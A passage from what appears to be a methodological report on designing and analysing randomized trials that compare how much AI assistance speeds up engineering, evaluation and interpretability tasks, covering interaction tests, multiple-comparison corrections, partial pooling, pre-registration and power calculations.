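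The mistake is common. In the biological studies covered by *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, researchers who compared a treatment's effects in males and females tested for an interaction only 29% of the time. Most of the others noted only that one sex had a p-value below 0.05 and the other did not.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap can mislead in the other direction. If the engineering ratio had been 0.55 instead of 0.70, its interval would run from 0.42 to 0.72 and overlap with the interpretability interval. The category difference would still be significant, at 1.55 with an interval from 1.05 to 2.28.

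### One test of all categories or one planned comparison

Comparing three categories pair by pair takes three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive unless the researchers correct for it. An omnibus test avoids this by testing a single hypothesis, that the time ratio is the same in all three categories. In the regression, this hypothesis is that $\lambda_V$ and $\lambda_P$ are both zero.

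The calculation is easiest to see when the estimates are independent. Write $\hat\theta_k$ for the log time ratio in category $k$, and $\bar\theta$ for the average of the three, weighted by precision. The test statistic adds up the squared distances from that average, each measured in standard errors:

$$Q = \sum_{k} \frac{(\hat\theta_k - \bar\theta)^2}{\text{SE}_k^2}$$

If all three true effects are equal, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. It has two degrees of freedom because the three distances are measured from the average of the same three estimates, so any two distances determine the third. The 5% threshold is 5.99. Dai and Stern (*A U-statistic-based test of treatment effect heterogeneity*, 2020) trace this type of test to work by Gail and Simon in 1985 and note that it assumes normally distributed estimates.

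A planned contrast is a comparison that researchers choose before seeing the data, such as interpretability against engineering. It has one degree of freedom, so its squared test statistic only has to exceed 3.84 to be significant. Suppose a trial finds time ratios of 0.55 for engineering, 0.70 for evaluation and 0.85 for interpretability, again with standard errors of 0.14. $Q$ is 4.85, with a p-value of 0.09. The squared statistic for the contrast between interpretability and engineering is almost the same, 4.83, but its p-value is 0.03. The omnibus test has the higher p-value because it also has to allow for differences that involve evaluation.

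The contrast between engineering and interpretability does not always have more power than the omnibus test. Suppose the contrast has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between the two, with equal precision in each category. If the ratio for evaluation lies midway between the other two, the omnibus test has about a 71% chance of detecting a difference. If evaluation has the same ratio as one of the others, that chance is about 83%, because the third category then adds evidence. If engineering and interpretability have the same ratio but evaluation differs from both, the contrast will almost always miss the difference.

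The contrast is the better main test for a company that wants to know whether interpretability will keep up with engineering, because the company already knows which two categories it wants to compare. An omnibus test suits an exploratory trial, where researchers have no good reason to expect a particular pattern. A significant omnibus result shows only that the ratios are not all equal, so the researchers still need pairwise comparisons to find which categories differ. A contrast can also combine categories, for instance by comparing engineering's log time ratio with the average of the other two.

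Even after a log transform, completion times sometimes include a few extreme values, such as a bug that takes twenty times as long as forecast. Dai and Stern propose a test that depends on rankings instead of averages. For two categories, it takes one task from each arm of each category, subtracts the no-AI outcome from the AI outcome within each category, and records which category has the smaller result. It repeats this for every possible set of four tasks, or 2.56 million sets if each category has 40 tasks per arm. If AI's effect is equal in both categories, each should have the smaller result about half the time. The procedure then combines the results for all pairs of categories into one omnibus test.

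Tests of this kind usually have more power than the standard test when outcomes are far from normally distributed, and slightly less when they are normally distributed. Dai and Stern's version doesn't adjust for task difficulty. Researchers could get most of the benefit of forecasts by using the log of the ratio of actual to forecast time as the outcome.

### Ratios or hours

In the example where engineering tasks fall from 4 hours to 2 and interpretability tasks from 10 to 6, AI saves more time per interpretability task (4 hours versus 2) but gives a larger speedup in engineering (2x versus 1.67x). Both comparisons are correct, so which category benefits more depends on whether the effect is measured in hours saved or as a ratio.

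A manager can use the ratio to judge whether interpretability will fall behind engineering if staffing stays the same. In a 40-hour week, an engineer goes from 10 tasks to 20 and an interpretability researcher from 4 tasks to 6.7. Output rises by a factor of 2 in engineering and 1.67 in interpretability, so the category difference is 2 / 1.67 = 1.2.

Hours saved matter when an organisation has to decide where to use limited AI access. If it has enough access for one more task, and the two tasks are equally valuable, it saves more time by using it on the interpretability task. Similarly, in epidemiology, the number of people who fall ill can matter more than the relative risk. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* reports that Rothman and other authors prefer to judge interactions between causes of disease by adding effects instead of multiplying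 them.

For research tasks, however, hours saved per task depend on how people divide their work. If someone splits the 10-hour interpretability task into two 5-hour tasks, AI cuts each to 3 hours and saves 2, the same as for an engineering task, but the ratio stays at 0.6. This is a good reason to make the ratio the main outcome in a trial where participants define their own tasks.

The scale researchers choose determines what "no difference" means. If AI halved the time in both categories, the ratios would be the same, but AI would save 5 hours on interpretability tasks and 2 on engineering tasks. When typical times without AI differ between categories and AI has some effect, the effects can't be equal on both scales. Researchers can report both, as long as they decide beforehand which one to test.

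Percentage of time saved is a third scale, and a poor one when speedups are large. Time ratios of 0.2 and 0.1 in two categories mean savings of 80% and 90%, and AI speeds up the second category twice as much as the first. Ratios of 0.9 and 0.8 mean savings of 10% and 20%, which are also ten percentage points apart, but AI speeds up the second category only 1.125 times as much as the first.

A regression on log times also estimates the ratio of geometric mean times, which may differ from the ratio of total hours. Becker and colleagues point out that the two ratios are equal if the unexplained variation $\varepsilon_i$ does not depend on the arm or the forecast. This condition could fail if AI finishes some tasks almost instantly and leads people to a wrong approach on others. Suppose that log times are normally distributed and that AI raises their residual standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.8.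 The ratio of average hours is then 15% higher than the ratio of geometric means, so a time ratio of 0.80 would correspond to only an 8% saving in total hours. If AI increases the spread of times more in interpretability than in engineering, the category difference in total hours will be larger than the regression estimate. Researchers should compare the spread of the residuals across arms in each category before they use the ratios to predict staffing needs.

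### Category is an observed attribute

A trial randomizes AI access but not task category, which is a property of the task. The time ratio in each category therefore estimates a causal effect of AI access, but the trial cannot establish that category causes the differences between those ratios. For example, it can show that AI helps less with the interpretability tasks in its sample, but not that AI helps less because they are interpretability tasks.

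Differences in task length could also explain a difference between categories. Suppose AI's time ratio depends only on task length, and is 0.5 for one-hour tasks and rises in proportion to the fourth root of length. If the engineering tasks all take 2 hours and the interpretability tasks all take 8, their ratios are 0.59 and 0.84, which differ by a factor of 1.41, even though an 8-hour engineering task would also have a ratio of 0.84.

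Familiarity with the code can also confound the comparison. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, AI slowed developers down more on issues they were more familiar with, although the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. If engineers work in a codebase they have known for years while interpretability researchers often start with unfamiliar code, this difference could raise the speedup measured for interpretability and hide part of a gap in favour of engineering.

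Researchers can account for such factors if they record them before assignment. For length, they add the term $\text{AI}_i \times \log F_i$ to the model, so that $\lambda_P$ compares the AI effects on interpretability and engineering tasks of equal forecast length. The forecast term already in the model adjusts for longer tasks taking more time, but not for the possibility that AI helps less with them. For familiarity, researchers need a rating for each task, and they add both the rating and its product with $\text{AI}_i$ to the model.

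Whether to adjust for task length depends on the purpose. The unadjusted difference of 1.41 is the right one for predicting how much faster a company's interpretability work will go, because the company's interpretability tasks are longer. The adjusted difference is better for finding out whether AI is worse at interpretability itself. A report can easily include both. The adjustment also requires the categories to overlap in task length. If no engineering task is longer than three hours and no interpretability task is shorter than five, the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of category without extrapolating.

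Differences in skill with AI tools are harder to record, so it is important to compare speedups within people who do more than one kind of work. In a trial with standard tasks, the organisers can also randomly assign tasks to qualified participants, so that the same mix of people works in each category.

### Interaction tests under stratified randomization

The usual interaction test is too cautious under fine strata because its standard error is too large. If the strata combine category and researcher, random assignment balances fast and slow researchers across the arms, so the estimate varies less from one possible assignment to the next. The usual standard error still counts the whole spread between fast and slow researchers as noise. Zhang and Ma prove their results without assuming that the regression describes how the data arose.

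The loss of power can be substantial. In one of Zhang and Ma's simulations, with 800 participants and two thirds of them in the treatment arm, the usual test at the 5% level gave false positives 1.6% of the time and detected a real interaction 36% of the time. A test that allowed for the strata had rates of 5.7% and 54%. This stratified-adjusted test compares the arms inside each stratum, then averages the results within each category, weighting by stratum size:

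$$\hat\tau_k = \sum_{s \text{ in category } k} \frac{n(s)}{n_k}\left(\bar{Y}_{\text{AI},s} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no AI},s}\right)$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of tasks in stratum $s$, $n_k$ is the number in category $k$, and each $\bar{Y}$ is an average outcome. With log time as the outcome, $\hat\tau_k$ is the log time ratio. Zhang and Ma extend the test to any number of categories. For three categories, this gives an omnibus test with two degrees of freedom.

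They also show that the adjusted test is valid for categories that were not used in the randomization. A trial that randomized tasks within researchers could therefore compare categories afterwards, as long as the category labels do not depend on the arm. But it would not control the number of tasks per arm in each category.

These results rest on two assumptions that a trial of AI assistance may not meet. The first is that there is a fixed number of strata, each growing with the trial. Blocks of four tasks sorted by forecast length are more like many tiny strata, so the results do not directly cover them. The second is that participants are independent. In medicine each patient usually contributes one outcome, whereas a researcher in an AI trial contributes a dozen or more.

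### Several tasks by the same person

Comparing categories within the same people removes differences in their pace and in how much AI helps them overall. It does not remove differences in the gap between categories, which may itself vary from person to person. Person $j$'s log time ratio in category $k$ can be written as

$$\theta_{jk} = \theta_k + u_j + v_{jk}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the average effect in that category, $u_j$ is how much person $j$'s effect departs from the average in every category, and $v_{jk}$ is a departure specific to one category. If everyone works in both categories, only the $v_{jk}$ terms remain in the comparison. Suppose $J$ people each do $m$ tasks in each of two categories, half in each arm. The variance of the estimated log category difference is then about

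$$\frac{1}{J}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{8\sigma^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the residual standard deviation and $\tau$ is the standard deviation, across people, of the gap between their two categories. Extra tasks per person shrink only the second term, so a trial needs enough people as well as enough tasks.

If the average category difference is a factor of 1.5, $\tau = 0.4$ puts about two thirds of people between 1.0 and 2.2. With this $\tau$, $\sigma = 0.6$, and 16 people each doing 8 tasks per category, the correct standard error is 0.18. An analysis that treats the 256 tasks as independent gives about 0.16 and would produce false positives about 9% of the time instead of 5%. With 32 tasks per person in each category, the false-positive rate would rise to about 21%, because the standard error from this analysis keeps shrinking as tasks are added, while the uncertainty from having only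 16 people does not.

Becker and colleagues reported standard errors that treat issues as independent. They argued that the econometric literature does not necessarily recommend clustering errors by developer when, as in their trial, the developers are not a random sample and AI is assigned issue by issue. Clustering barely changed the confidence interval, and a bootstrap that resampled developers and then their issues made it somewhat wider. Their argument is reasonable for a claim about those 16 developers, but conclusions about interpretability researchers in general require standard errors that allow for variation between people.

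A simple way to test for a difference is to calculate each person's gap between the two categories and run a t-test on the gaps. With 16 people, the estimate has to be at least 2.13 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. A regression with standard errors clustered by person does much the same and keeps the forecast adjustment, but it needs a small-sample correction with so few people. A multilevel model estimates the spread of $u_j$ and $v_{jk}$ directly and can also include people who work in only one category.

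Even a good standard error doesn't help much when a subgroup contains very few people. In Becker and colleagues' trial, the only developer with more than 50 hours of experience with the Cursor code editor finished tasks about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having misstated their prior experience and belonging in the same group. Adding that developer's tasks moved the estimate to roughly zero. A trial with two interpretability researchers could go wrong in the same way, however many tasks each of them completes.

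### Randomization tests

Randomization tests calculate a p-value by repeating the trial's random assignment instead of relying on a formula for large samples. The standard version tests the hypothesis that AI makes no difference to any task. Under this hypothesis, each task would have taken the same time in the other arm, so the researchers know what result every possible assignment would have produced and can see how unusual the real one is.

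Testing for a difference between categories is harder, because AI may well have an effect that is equal in all of them. The researchers have to work out what each task's time would have been in the other arm:

1. They pick a common time ratio, say 0.7. A task that took 7 hours with AI would then have taken 10 hours without it, and the reverse.
2. They repeat the original shuffle thousands of times, within the original blocks, and calculate the category difference each time.
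3. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a category difference at least as far from 1 as the real one, on the log scale.
4. They repeat the procedure for every plausible common ratio and keep the largest p-value.

*Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) uses the same idea to test whether an effect is constant across all units. It uses a result by Berger and Boos to show that the test is valid even though the true average effect is unknown. The shuffles must follow the trial's design, so if the trial randomized people, researchers shuffle people. They must not shuffle the category labels, because the trial did not assign those at random.

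Permutation tests suit small trials, though a very small trial has few possible shuffles. Twelve tasks in three blocks of four can be shuffled in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, so the p-value cannot be below about 0.005.

This procedure assumes AI multiplies the time of every task by the same factor. If AI helped both categories equally on average but its effect varied much more from task to task within one of them, the test might reject the hypothesis because of that variation rather than a difference in average speedups. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes constant effects as implausible in many settings. A partial remedy is to divide the category difference, on the log scale, by a standard error that allows for unequal variation before comparing it across shuffles. *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance* (2016) develops a statistic that is robust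 to varying effects for the related problem of comparing several treatments.

*Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) uses some of the participants in each subgroup to fit a shared model of the treatment's effect, and the rest to test for an effect within each subgroup. This adds power, which would be useful for a small category such as interpretability. But the p-values are for tests of whether AI has an effect in each category, so comparing them would repeat the error of concluding that two speedups differ because one is significant and the other is not.

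## Multiple comparisons and pre-registration

### How the comparisons multiply

With $k$ categories there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to compare. If AI helps every category equally and researchers test each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, rises quickly:

| Categories | Pairs | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12% |
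| 4 | 6 | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 29% |

These figures assume that the trial measures every category equally precisely. They would be 14%, 26% and 40% if the tests were independent, but some comparisons share a category. If engineering tasks happen to go unusually well with AI, this affects all the comparisons that involve engineering, so false positives tend to occur in the same trials.

The choice of scale and adjustments can add tests, as well as the number of pairs. A researcher who compares three pairs on two scales (ratios and hours), with and without an adjustment for task length, has twelve p-values to choose from. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a reporting guide for trials of social and psychological programmes, therefore asks authors to state how many analyses they ran for each outcome and which ones they had planned.

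Medical researchers seldom correct for multiple comparisons when they compare subgroups of patients. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reviewed 85 published trials and found that 77 made no allowance for the number of subgroup analyses. Of the other eight, one used the Bonferroni correction, two used Holm's, and five set a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Most of the 27 clinical trials units that answered a survey would not consider adjusting either. Leaving out the correction does little harm when subgroups are a side question and nobody acts on the results. But when a trial's purpose is to compare categories, the comparison is the main result and needs the protection against false positives that a main result normally gets.

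### Corrections applied to one set of results

In an invented trial, the time ratios are 0.50 for engineering, 0.79 for evaluation and 0.90 for interpretability, each with a standard error of 0.14 on the log scale. The table gives the p-value for each pair before correction and after each of four corrections. In every column, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Comparison | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Omnibus first | False discovery rate |
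|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and engineering | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Evaluation and engineering | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Interpretability and evaluation | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which for three tests is the same as testing each at 5%/3 = 1.67%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related. After the correction, the second comparison, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.021, is no longer significant.

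Holm's method recovers some of that loss. It takes the p-values from smallest to largest, tests the first at 5%/3, the second at 5%/2 and the third at 5%, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.003 and 0.021 pass, the second because it is below 0.025, and 0.51 fails. The later thresholds can be looser because, if the first rejection is right, at most two equalities can still be true, so the 5% needs splitting only two ways. If the first rejection is wrong, the trial already has a false positive, and further mistakes don't change the chance of having at least one. Holm's method never rejects fewer comparisons than Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

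In the omnibus-first procedure, researchers test every pair at the ordinary 5% level only if the omnibus test is significant. In the example, $Q$ is 9.7 (p = 0.008), so they test the pairs and find two significant differences.

With exactly three categories this needs no further correction. There are only three possible situations:

- All three true ratios are equal. A false positive then requires the omnibus test to reject, which happens 5% of the time.
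- Two ratios are equal and the third differs. Only one pair can produce a false positive, and researchers test it at 5%.
- All three differ, and no false positive is possible.

The argument fails with four categories. Suppose AI speeds up engineering far more than the other three categories, which it speeds up equally. The omnibus test will almost always reject because of engineering. Researchers then compare the three equal categories with each other, testing each pair at 5%, and have a 12% chance of at least one false positive. With five categories, four of them equal, the chance is 20%. A trial that splits engineering into data work and training code has four categories, so it should use Holm's method instead.

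Running the omnibus test first can also miss a significant contrast when there are three categories. In the earlier example, the omnibus p-value was 0.09, so the procedure would have stopped before testing the contrast between interpretability and engineering, which was significant.

The last column of the table is for controlling a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare significant. The usual method sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/$m$, the next with 5% × 2/$m$ and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares that one and all smaller ones significant. With three tests, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05.

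False discovery rate control works well for long lists of comparisons. In a trial that tested sixty kinds of task, Bonferroni would require each p-value to be below 0.0008, but a researcher who only wants a shortlist of tasks to study further may accept that about one in twenty entries is wrong. False discovery rate control works poorly for three comparisons, because a very strong result for one pair loosens the threshold for the others, and it gives no guarantee to a reader who cares about one particular pair.

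### One primary contrast

The simplest way to avoid a correction is to name one primary contrast before the trial, test it at 5%, and label every other comparison exploratory. In the invented trial, the primary contrast between interpretability and engineering is significant (p = 0.003). The researchers would report the gap between evaluation and engineering with its confidence interval, as something for a later trial to check.

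Labeling a result exploratory has to affect the conclusions as well as the table headings. If a company moves staff because of an exploratory result, it has in practice treated that result as a second main test. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* recommends ranking hypotheses by plausibility before the trial and correcting the planned ones for multiple testing. It advises against giving any p-value for hypotheses that came from looking at the data.

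Researchers with more than one comparison to test can also test them in a fixed order, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first result that isn't significant. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, reproduces such a plan from a trial of statins. The investigators planned to test major cardiovascular events first, and survival without disability only if the first result was significant. This method needs no correction because the first false positive can only come from the first comparison on the list with no real difference, and that test has a 5% error rate.

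The order of the tests affects which differences a trial finds, so it has to be on record before anyone sees results. In the invented data, a trial that tested interpretability against engineering, then evaluation against engineering, then interpretability against evaluation would find the first two differences. If interpretability against evaluation came first, the procedure would stop at 0.51 and find nothing.

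All of these methods except the single primary contrast reduce statistical power, which is already limited in a small trial. If one pair of categories matters most, a single primary contrast is the best choice, perhaps followed by tests of the other two pairs in a fixed order.

### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple comparisons change the threshold or the p-value but not the estimates, so the largest of several observed gaps is still too large on average. If all three true ratios were equal and each estimate had a standard error of 0.14 on the log scale, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 0.24, a factor of 1.27.

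Partial pooling deals with the estimates themselves. A hierarchical model treats the true log time ratios of the categories as draws from a common distribution with standard deviation $\omega$, and pulls each estimate towards the average:

$$\hat\theta_k^{\text{pooled}} = \bar\theta + w(\hat\theta_k - \bar\theta), \qquad w = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here $\hat\theta_k$ is the log time ratio that the trial measured in category $k$, and $\bar\theta$ is the average across categories. The weight $w$ is the fraction of each category's distance from the average that remains after shrinkage. If the categories truly differ a lot, $\omega$ is large and the estimates barely move. If sampling error could explain most of the differences, $w$ is close to zero and the estimates all end up close to $\bar\theta$.

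In the invented trial, the variance of the three log ratios is 0.095. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.020, which leaves 0.076 for real differences, so $\omega$ is about 0.28 and $w$ about 0.79. The time ratios move from 0.50, 0.79 and 0.90 to 0.54, 0.77 and 0.86, and the category difference between interpretability and engineering falls from 1.8 to 1.6. A category measured less precisely would move further, because doubling its standard error would reduce its weight to 0.49.

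Supporters of partial pooling argue that it makes correction unnecessary, and calculations for three equally precise categories support this. When the true ratios are equal, the observed variance is no larger than sampling error would produce in about 63% of trials, so the estimate of $\omega$ is zero and every estimated gap disappears. Intervals based on the pooled estimates would give at least one false positive in about 4.5% of trials, compared with 12% for uncorrected tests. The pooled estimates also help a manager decide how large a gap to plan for, which a corrected p-value does not.

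The weak point is $\omega$. Three categories provide only three numbers from which to estimate a spread, and a 95% confidence interval for $\omega$ in the invented trial runs from about 0.08 to 1.9. Analysts usually add a prior distribution, which expresses what values they consider plausible before seeing the data, and with so few categories the prior has a large influence on the answer. The table shows the results when the analyst fixes $\omega$ at different values:

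| Assumed $\omega$ | Share of the gap kept | Category difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.53 |
| 0.28 | 79% | 1.60 | 1.13 to 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 1.72 | 1.19 to 2.51 |
| No pooling | 100% | 1.80 | 1.22 to 2.65 |

Given the same data, an analyst who expects categories to differ by about 10% would report no clear difference, while one who expects larger gaps would report a substantial one. For this reason, the SPIRIT explanation recommends stating the priors and the model in the protocol when a Bayesian analysis is planned.

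Another objection is that the model assumes, before any data are collected, that AI is no more likely to give a large speedup in one category than in another. If researchers have good reason to expect AI to help most with engineering, pulling the engineering estimate towards the average will understate the gap. Whether this matters depends on which mistake is worse. A company worried that interpretability will fall behind may prefer overestimating the gap to underestimating it.

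Partial pooling also protects less against false positives when there are more categories. If engineering differs greatly from four other categories that are equal to each other, the estimate of $\omega$ is large and the model hardly pools anything. Comparisons among the four equal categories then produce false positives almost as often as they would without correction. The omnibus-first procedure fails in the same way. A distribution that allows for outliers would help, but fitting it well requires many categories.

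Partial pooling is a poor replacement for the main test in a trial of three categories, though it is useful for reporting the size of the gaps between them afterwards. It is a better option with dozens of task types, whose spread is easier to estimate.

### A cut-off chosen after the data

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, March 2026) shows how easily an analyst can widen a gap without being dishonest. TFD reanalysed data from METR's second trial of software developers, in which AI cut completion times by about 6% across the whole sample. TFD then asked a reasonable question, whether AI helped more on tasks where developers had expected it to help more. These expectations came from the forecasts with and without AI that developers made before assignment.

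TFD first used the raw difference between the two forecasts, but the results were odd, possibly because of outliers. The next version split the tasks by whether the forecast without AI was at least 60 minutes longer than the forecast with AI. AI reduced task time by 12% for tasks that met this cut-off and by 5% for the rest.

TFD chose the 60-minute cut-off after experimenting and finding that higher cut-offs seemed to produce larger gaps. TFD wanted an estimate that leaned towards large speedups, to see how far the withholding of tasks might have distorted METR's result. TFD also says that the post focuses on estimation rather than uncertainty, and that none of its numbers is a best guess. The figures of 5% and 12% therefore illustrate what a favourable split can produce, and are weak evidence that AI's effect differs between the two kinds of task.

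The post gives no confidence intervals and no interaction test. METR's published intervals for returning and new developers suggest a standard error of about 0.06 for everyone combined. The difference between two equal halves of the tasks would then have a standard error of about 0.12, and an uneven split would make it larger. The gap between time ratios of 0.95 and 0.88 is 0.08 on the log scale, so chance could easily produce it even if TFD had fixed the cut-off in advance.

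Searching for a cut-off makes chance findings more common. If AI's effect doesn't depend on the forecasts, a researcher who tries the two cut-offs that divide the tasks into thirds and reports the more significant one gets a false positive about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Trying more cut-offs raises that rate further. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, says researchers should avoid choosing cut-offs to achieve significance, and that arbitrary ones discard information and reduce power. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* adds that the choice of cut-off can bias the result.

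The 60-minute rule also confounds task length with how well a task suits AI, because only tasks that take more than an hour without AI can qualify. A better analysis would keep the forecasts as continuous numbers, take the log of their ratio, and estimate how AI's effect changes with it. Analysts of a trial of research categories face the same temptation whenever raters have to turn a continuous quantity into a label. For example, they could widen or narrow the gap between categories by moving the 60% threshold for mixed tasks to 50% or 75% after seeing the results.

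To guess at the effect of missing tasks, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them more. It based the size of this adjustment partly on the gap between 5% and 12%, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

Other figures in the post are better supported. TFD fitted a model in which AI's effect varies between developers, which pulls each developer's estimate towards a shared average of 7%. The largest estimate for one developer was 25%. Dozens of developers give a much better idea of the spread than three categories would, although the largest estimate is still the one most likely to be inflated by luck.

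### Judging a difference between categories

Medical researchers have long seen later trials fail to confirm subgroup findings, and have written several lists of questions for judging such findings. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes one of these, ICEMAN, whose questions include whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, and whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* adds the questions of when the researchers specified the analysis and whether they limited it to a few subgroups.

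Published trials often do not meet these criteria. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* examined trials in patients with chronic disease and found 43 that reported subgroup analyses. Seven had stated a hypothesis in advance, and none had stated its direction.

Predicting the direction of a gap makes the prediction harder to satisfy by luck. If researchers predict that AI will speed up engineering more than interpretability, and there is no real difference, a two-sided test at the 5% level will show a significant gap in that direction only 2.5% of the time. The two-sided test also lets them report a large gap in the opposite direction, but that result deserves much less confidence than one they predicted. A trial of AI research would be weaker on prior evidence, because the expectation that engineering will speed up most still rests mainly on opinion.

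### What the pre-registration must fix

A pre-registration is a public, dated record of the hypotheses, design and analysis, made before the researchers see outcome data. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist of 34 items for trial protocols, including the outcomes, the sample size, the strata, the analysis of missing data and any plans for stopping early. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the companion checklist for finished trials. It has 30 items and requires authors to separate planned analyses from later ones and to explain important changes. Neither checklist recommends how to design or analyse a trial, as Hopewell and colleagues point out, so a badly designed trial could satisfy every item.

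For a trial comparing speedups across categories, the record could read like this:

| Item | Example of what to fix |
|---|---|
| Category rules | Written definitions; two raters label each task before assignment and a third settles disagreements; tasks below 60% of one kind of work count as mixed |
| Primary contrast and direction | Interpretability time ratio divided by engineering time ratio, expected to be above 1; two-sided test at 5% |
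| Other comparisons | Evaluation against each of the others, reported with intervals and labelled exploratory |
| Time scale | Log of hands-on hours until the participant submits the task; hours saved as a secondary outcome |
| Covariates | Category and log forecast; a second model adds the interaction between AI and log forecast; standard errors allow for several tasks per person |
| Exclusions | None after assignment in the main analysis |
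| Unfinished tasks | Each counts as taking at least the hours already spent on it |
| Stopping rule | 240 tasks or six months, whichever comes first; nobody sees results by arm before then |

The choice of time scale includes whether to count hands-on or elapsed hours, as well as whether to compare ratios or hours. Because training runs and AI agents can keep going while people do something else, hands-on and elapsed hours can give different time ratios, and the difference probably varies by category. An analyst who can choose between them later therefore has two chances of finding a significant gap.

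The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways to handle participants who use AI when they shouldn't, including removing them and offering an amnesty after the study for those who admit it. An amnesty is an easy way to learn how common the problem was. Removing rule-breakers from the main analysis can undo the randomization, because people are most likely to cheat on tasks that are painful to do by hand, and deleting those tasks leaves the no-AI arm with the easier ones. The SPIRIT explanation reports a study of 310 medical trials in which analyses that departed from the assigned groups produced larger effect estimates. Keeping every task in its assigned arm avoids this problem, and researchers can also report the results without the rule-breakers as a check.

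Unfinished tasks can distort the comparison just as much. Suppose participants attempt 20 interpretability tasks without AI. They finish 16 in a typical time of 5 hours and abandon the other 4 after 10 hours, though each would have taken 20. With AI, they finish all 20 in a typical time of 5 hours. The true ratio of time with AI to time without it is 0.76. Dropping the abandoned tasks gives 1.0, as if AI made no difference, and counting them as 10-hour tasks gives 0.87. A regression that treats each abandoned task as taking at least 10 hours can come closer, but it has to assume something about how much longer such tasks usually take. The CONSORT explanation warns against a similar shortcut in medicine, replacing a patient's missing final result with the last recorded one. If participants abandon interpretability tasks more often than engineering tasks, the way abandoned tasks are counted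 can by itself create or hide a difference between the two categories.

The stopping rule prevents researchers from ending the trial when the results look good. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive. Stopping early because of good results also exaggerates effects. The CONSORT explanation describes a review of 143 medical trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. The trials with the fewest recorded events reported the largest benefits. Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results, such as running out of money, is unlikely to cause bias. A new AI model could be such a reason if researchers list it in the record beforehand and whoever decides to stop hasn't seen the data.

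Block sizes should stay out of the public record if participants submit tasks one at a time, because knowing them makes assignments easier to predict. The SPIRIT explanation recommends describing the blocks in a file that the people who enrol participants and assign them to groups can't see. The strata and their boundaries can stay public.

Pre-registration works only if someone compares the record with the published paper. According to the SPIRIT explanation, a systematic review found that the planned analysis differed from the published one in up to half of the studies it covered. A change can be reasonable, for instance when a new tool makes the original measure of time meaningless. The researchers can then report both analyses and explain the change.

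A pre-registration can also commit the people who will use the results. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested pre-registering what different results would imply in the real world. Before the trial, a company could write that it will move engineers to interpretability if the whole interval for the category difference lies above 1.2, and run a larger trial if the interval includes both 1 and 1.5. It would then have to decide how large a gap matters before it knows which answer would be convenient.

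## How small a difference a trial can detect

Once a company has decided how large a gap in speedup between categories would change its plans, researchers can work out how many tasks they need to detect a gap that large. That number depends mostly on how unpredictable completion times are.

### The formula

Suppose each category has $n$ tasks, half of them in each arm. Let $s$ be the residual standard deviation, the spread of log completion times that remains after the analysis accounts for the arm and the forecast. The average log time in one arm then has a variance of $s^2/(n/2)$, or $2s^2/n$. The log time ratio in a category is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is $4s^2/n$. Subtracting one category's log time ratio from another's doubles the variance again, and the standard error of the log category difference is

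$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{8s^2}{n}} = s\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}}$$

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true category difference that the trial would find significant with a stated probability, here 80%. Estimates from repeated trials would form a bell curve around the true value. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so the true log difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

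$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = \exp\!\left(2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}}\right)$$

The result is a factor. A trial that can detect a category difference of 1.7 can equally detect its reciprocal, 0.59.

### How unpredictable the tasks are

METR's first trial gives a rough estimate of $s$. Its interval for the time ratio, 1.02 to 1.39, implies a standard error of 0.079 on the log scale. With 136 tasks in one arm and 110 in the other, the standard error is $s\sqrt{1/136 + 1/110} = 0.128s$, so $s \approx 0.62$. About two thirds of tasks would then take between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the model predicts, even though the model includes the developer's forecast.

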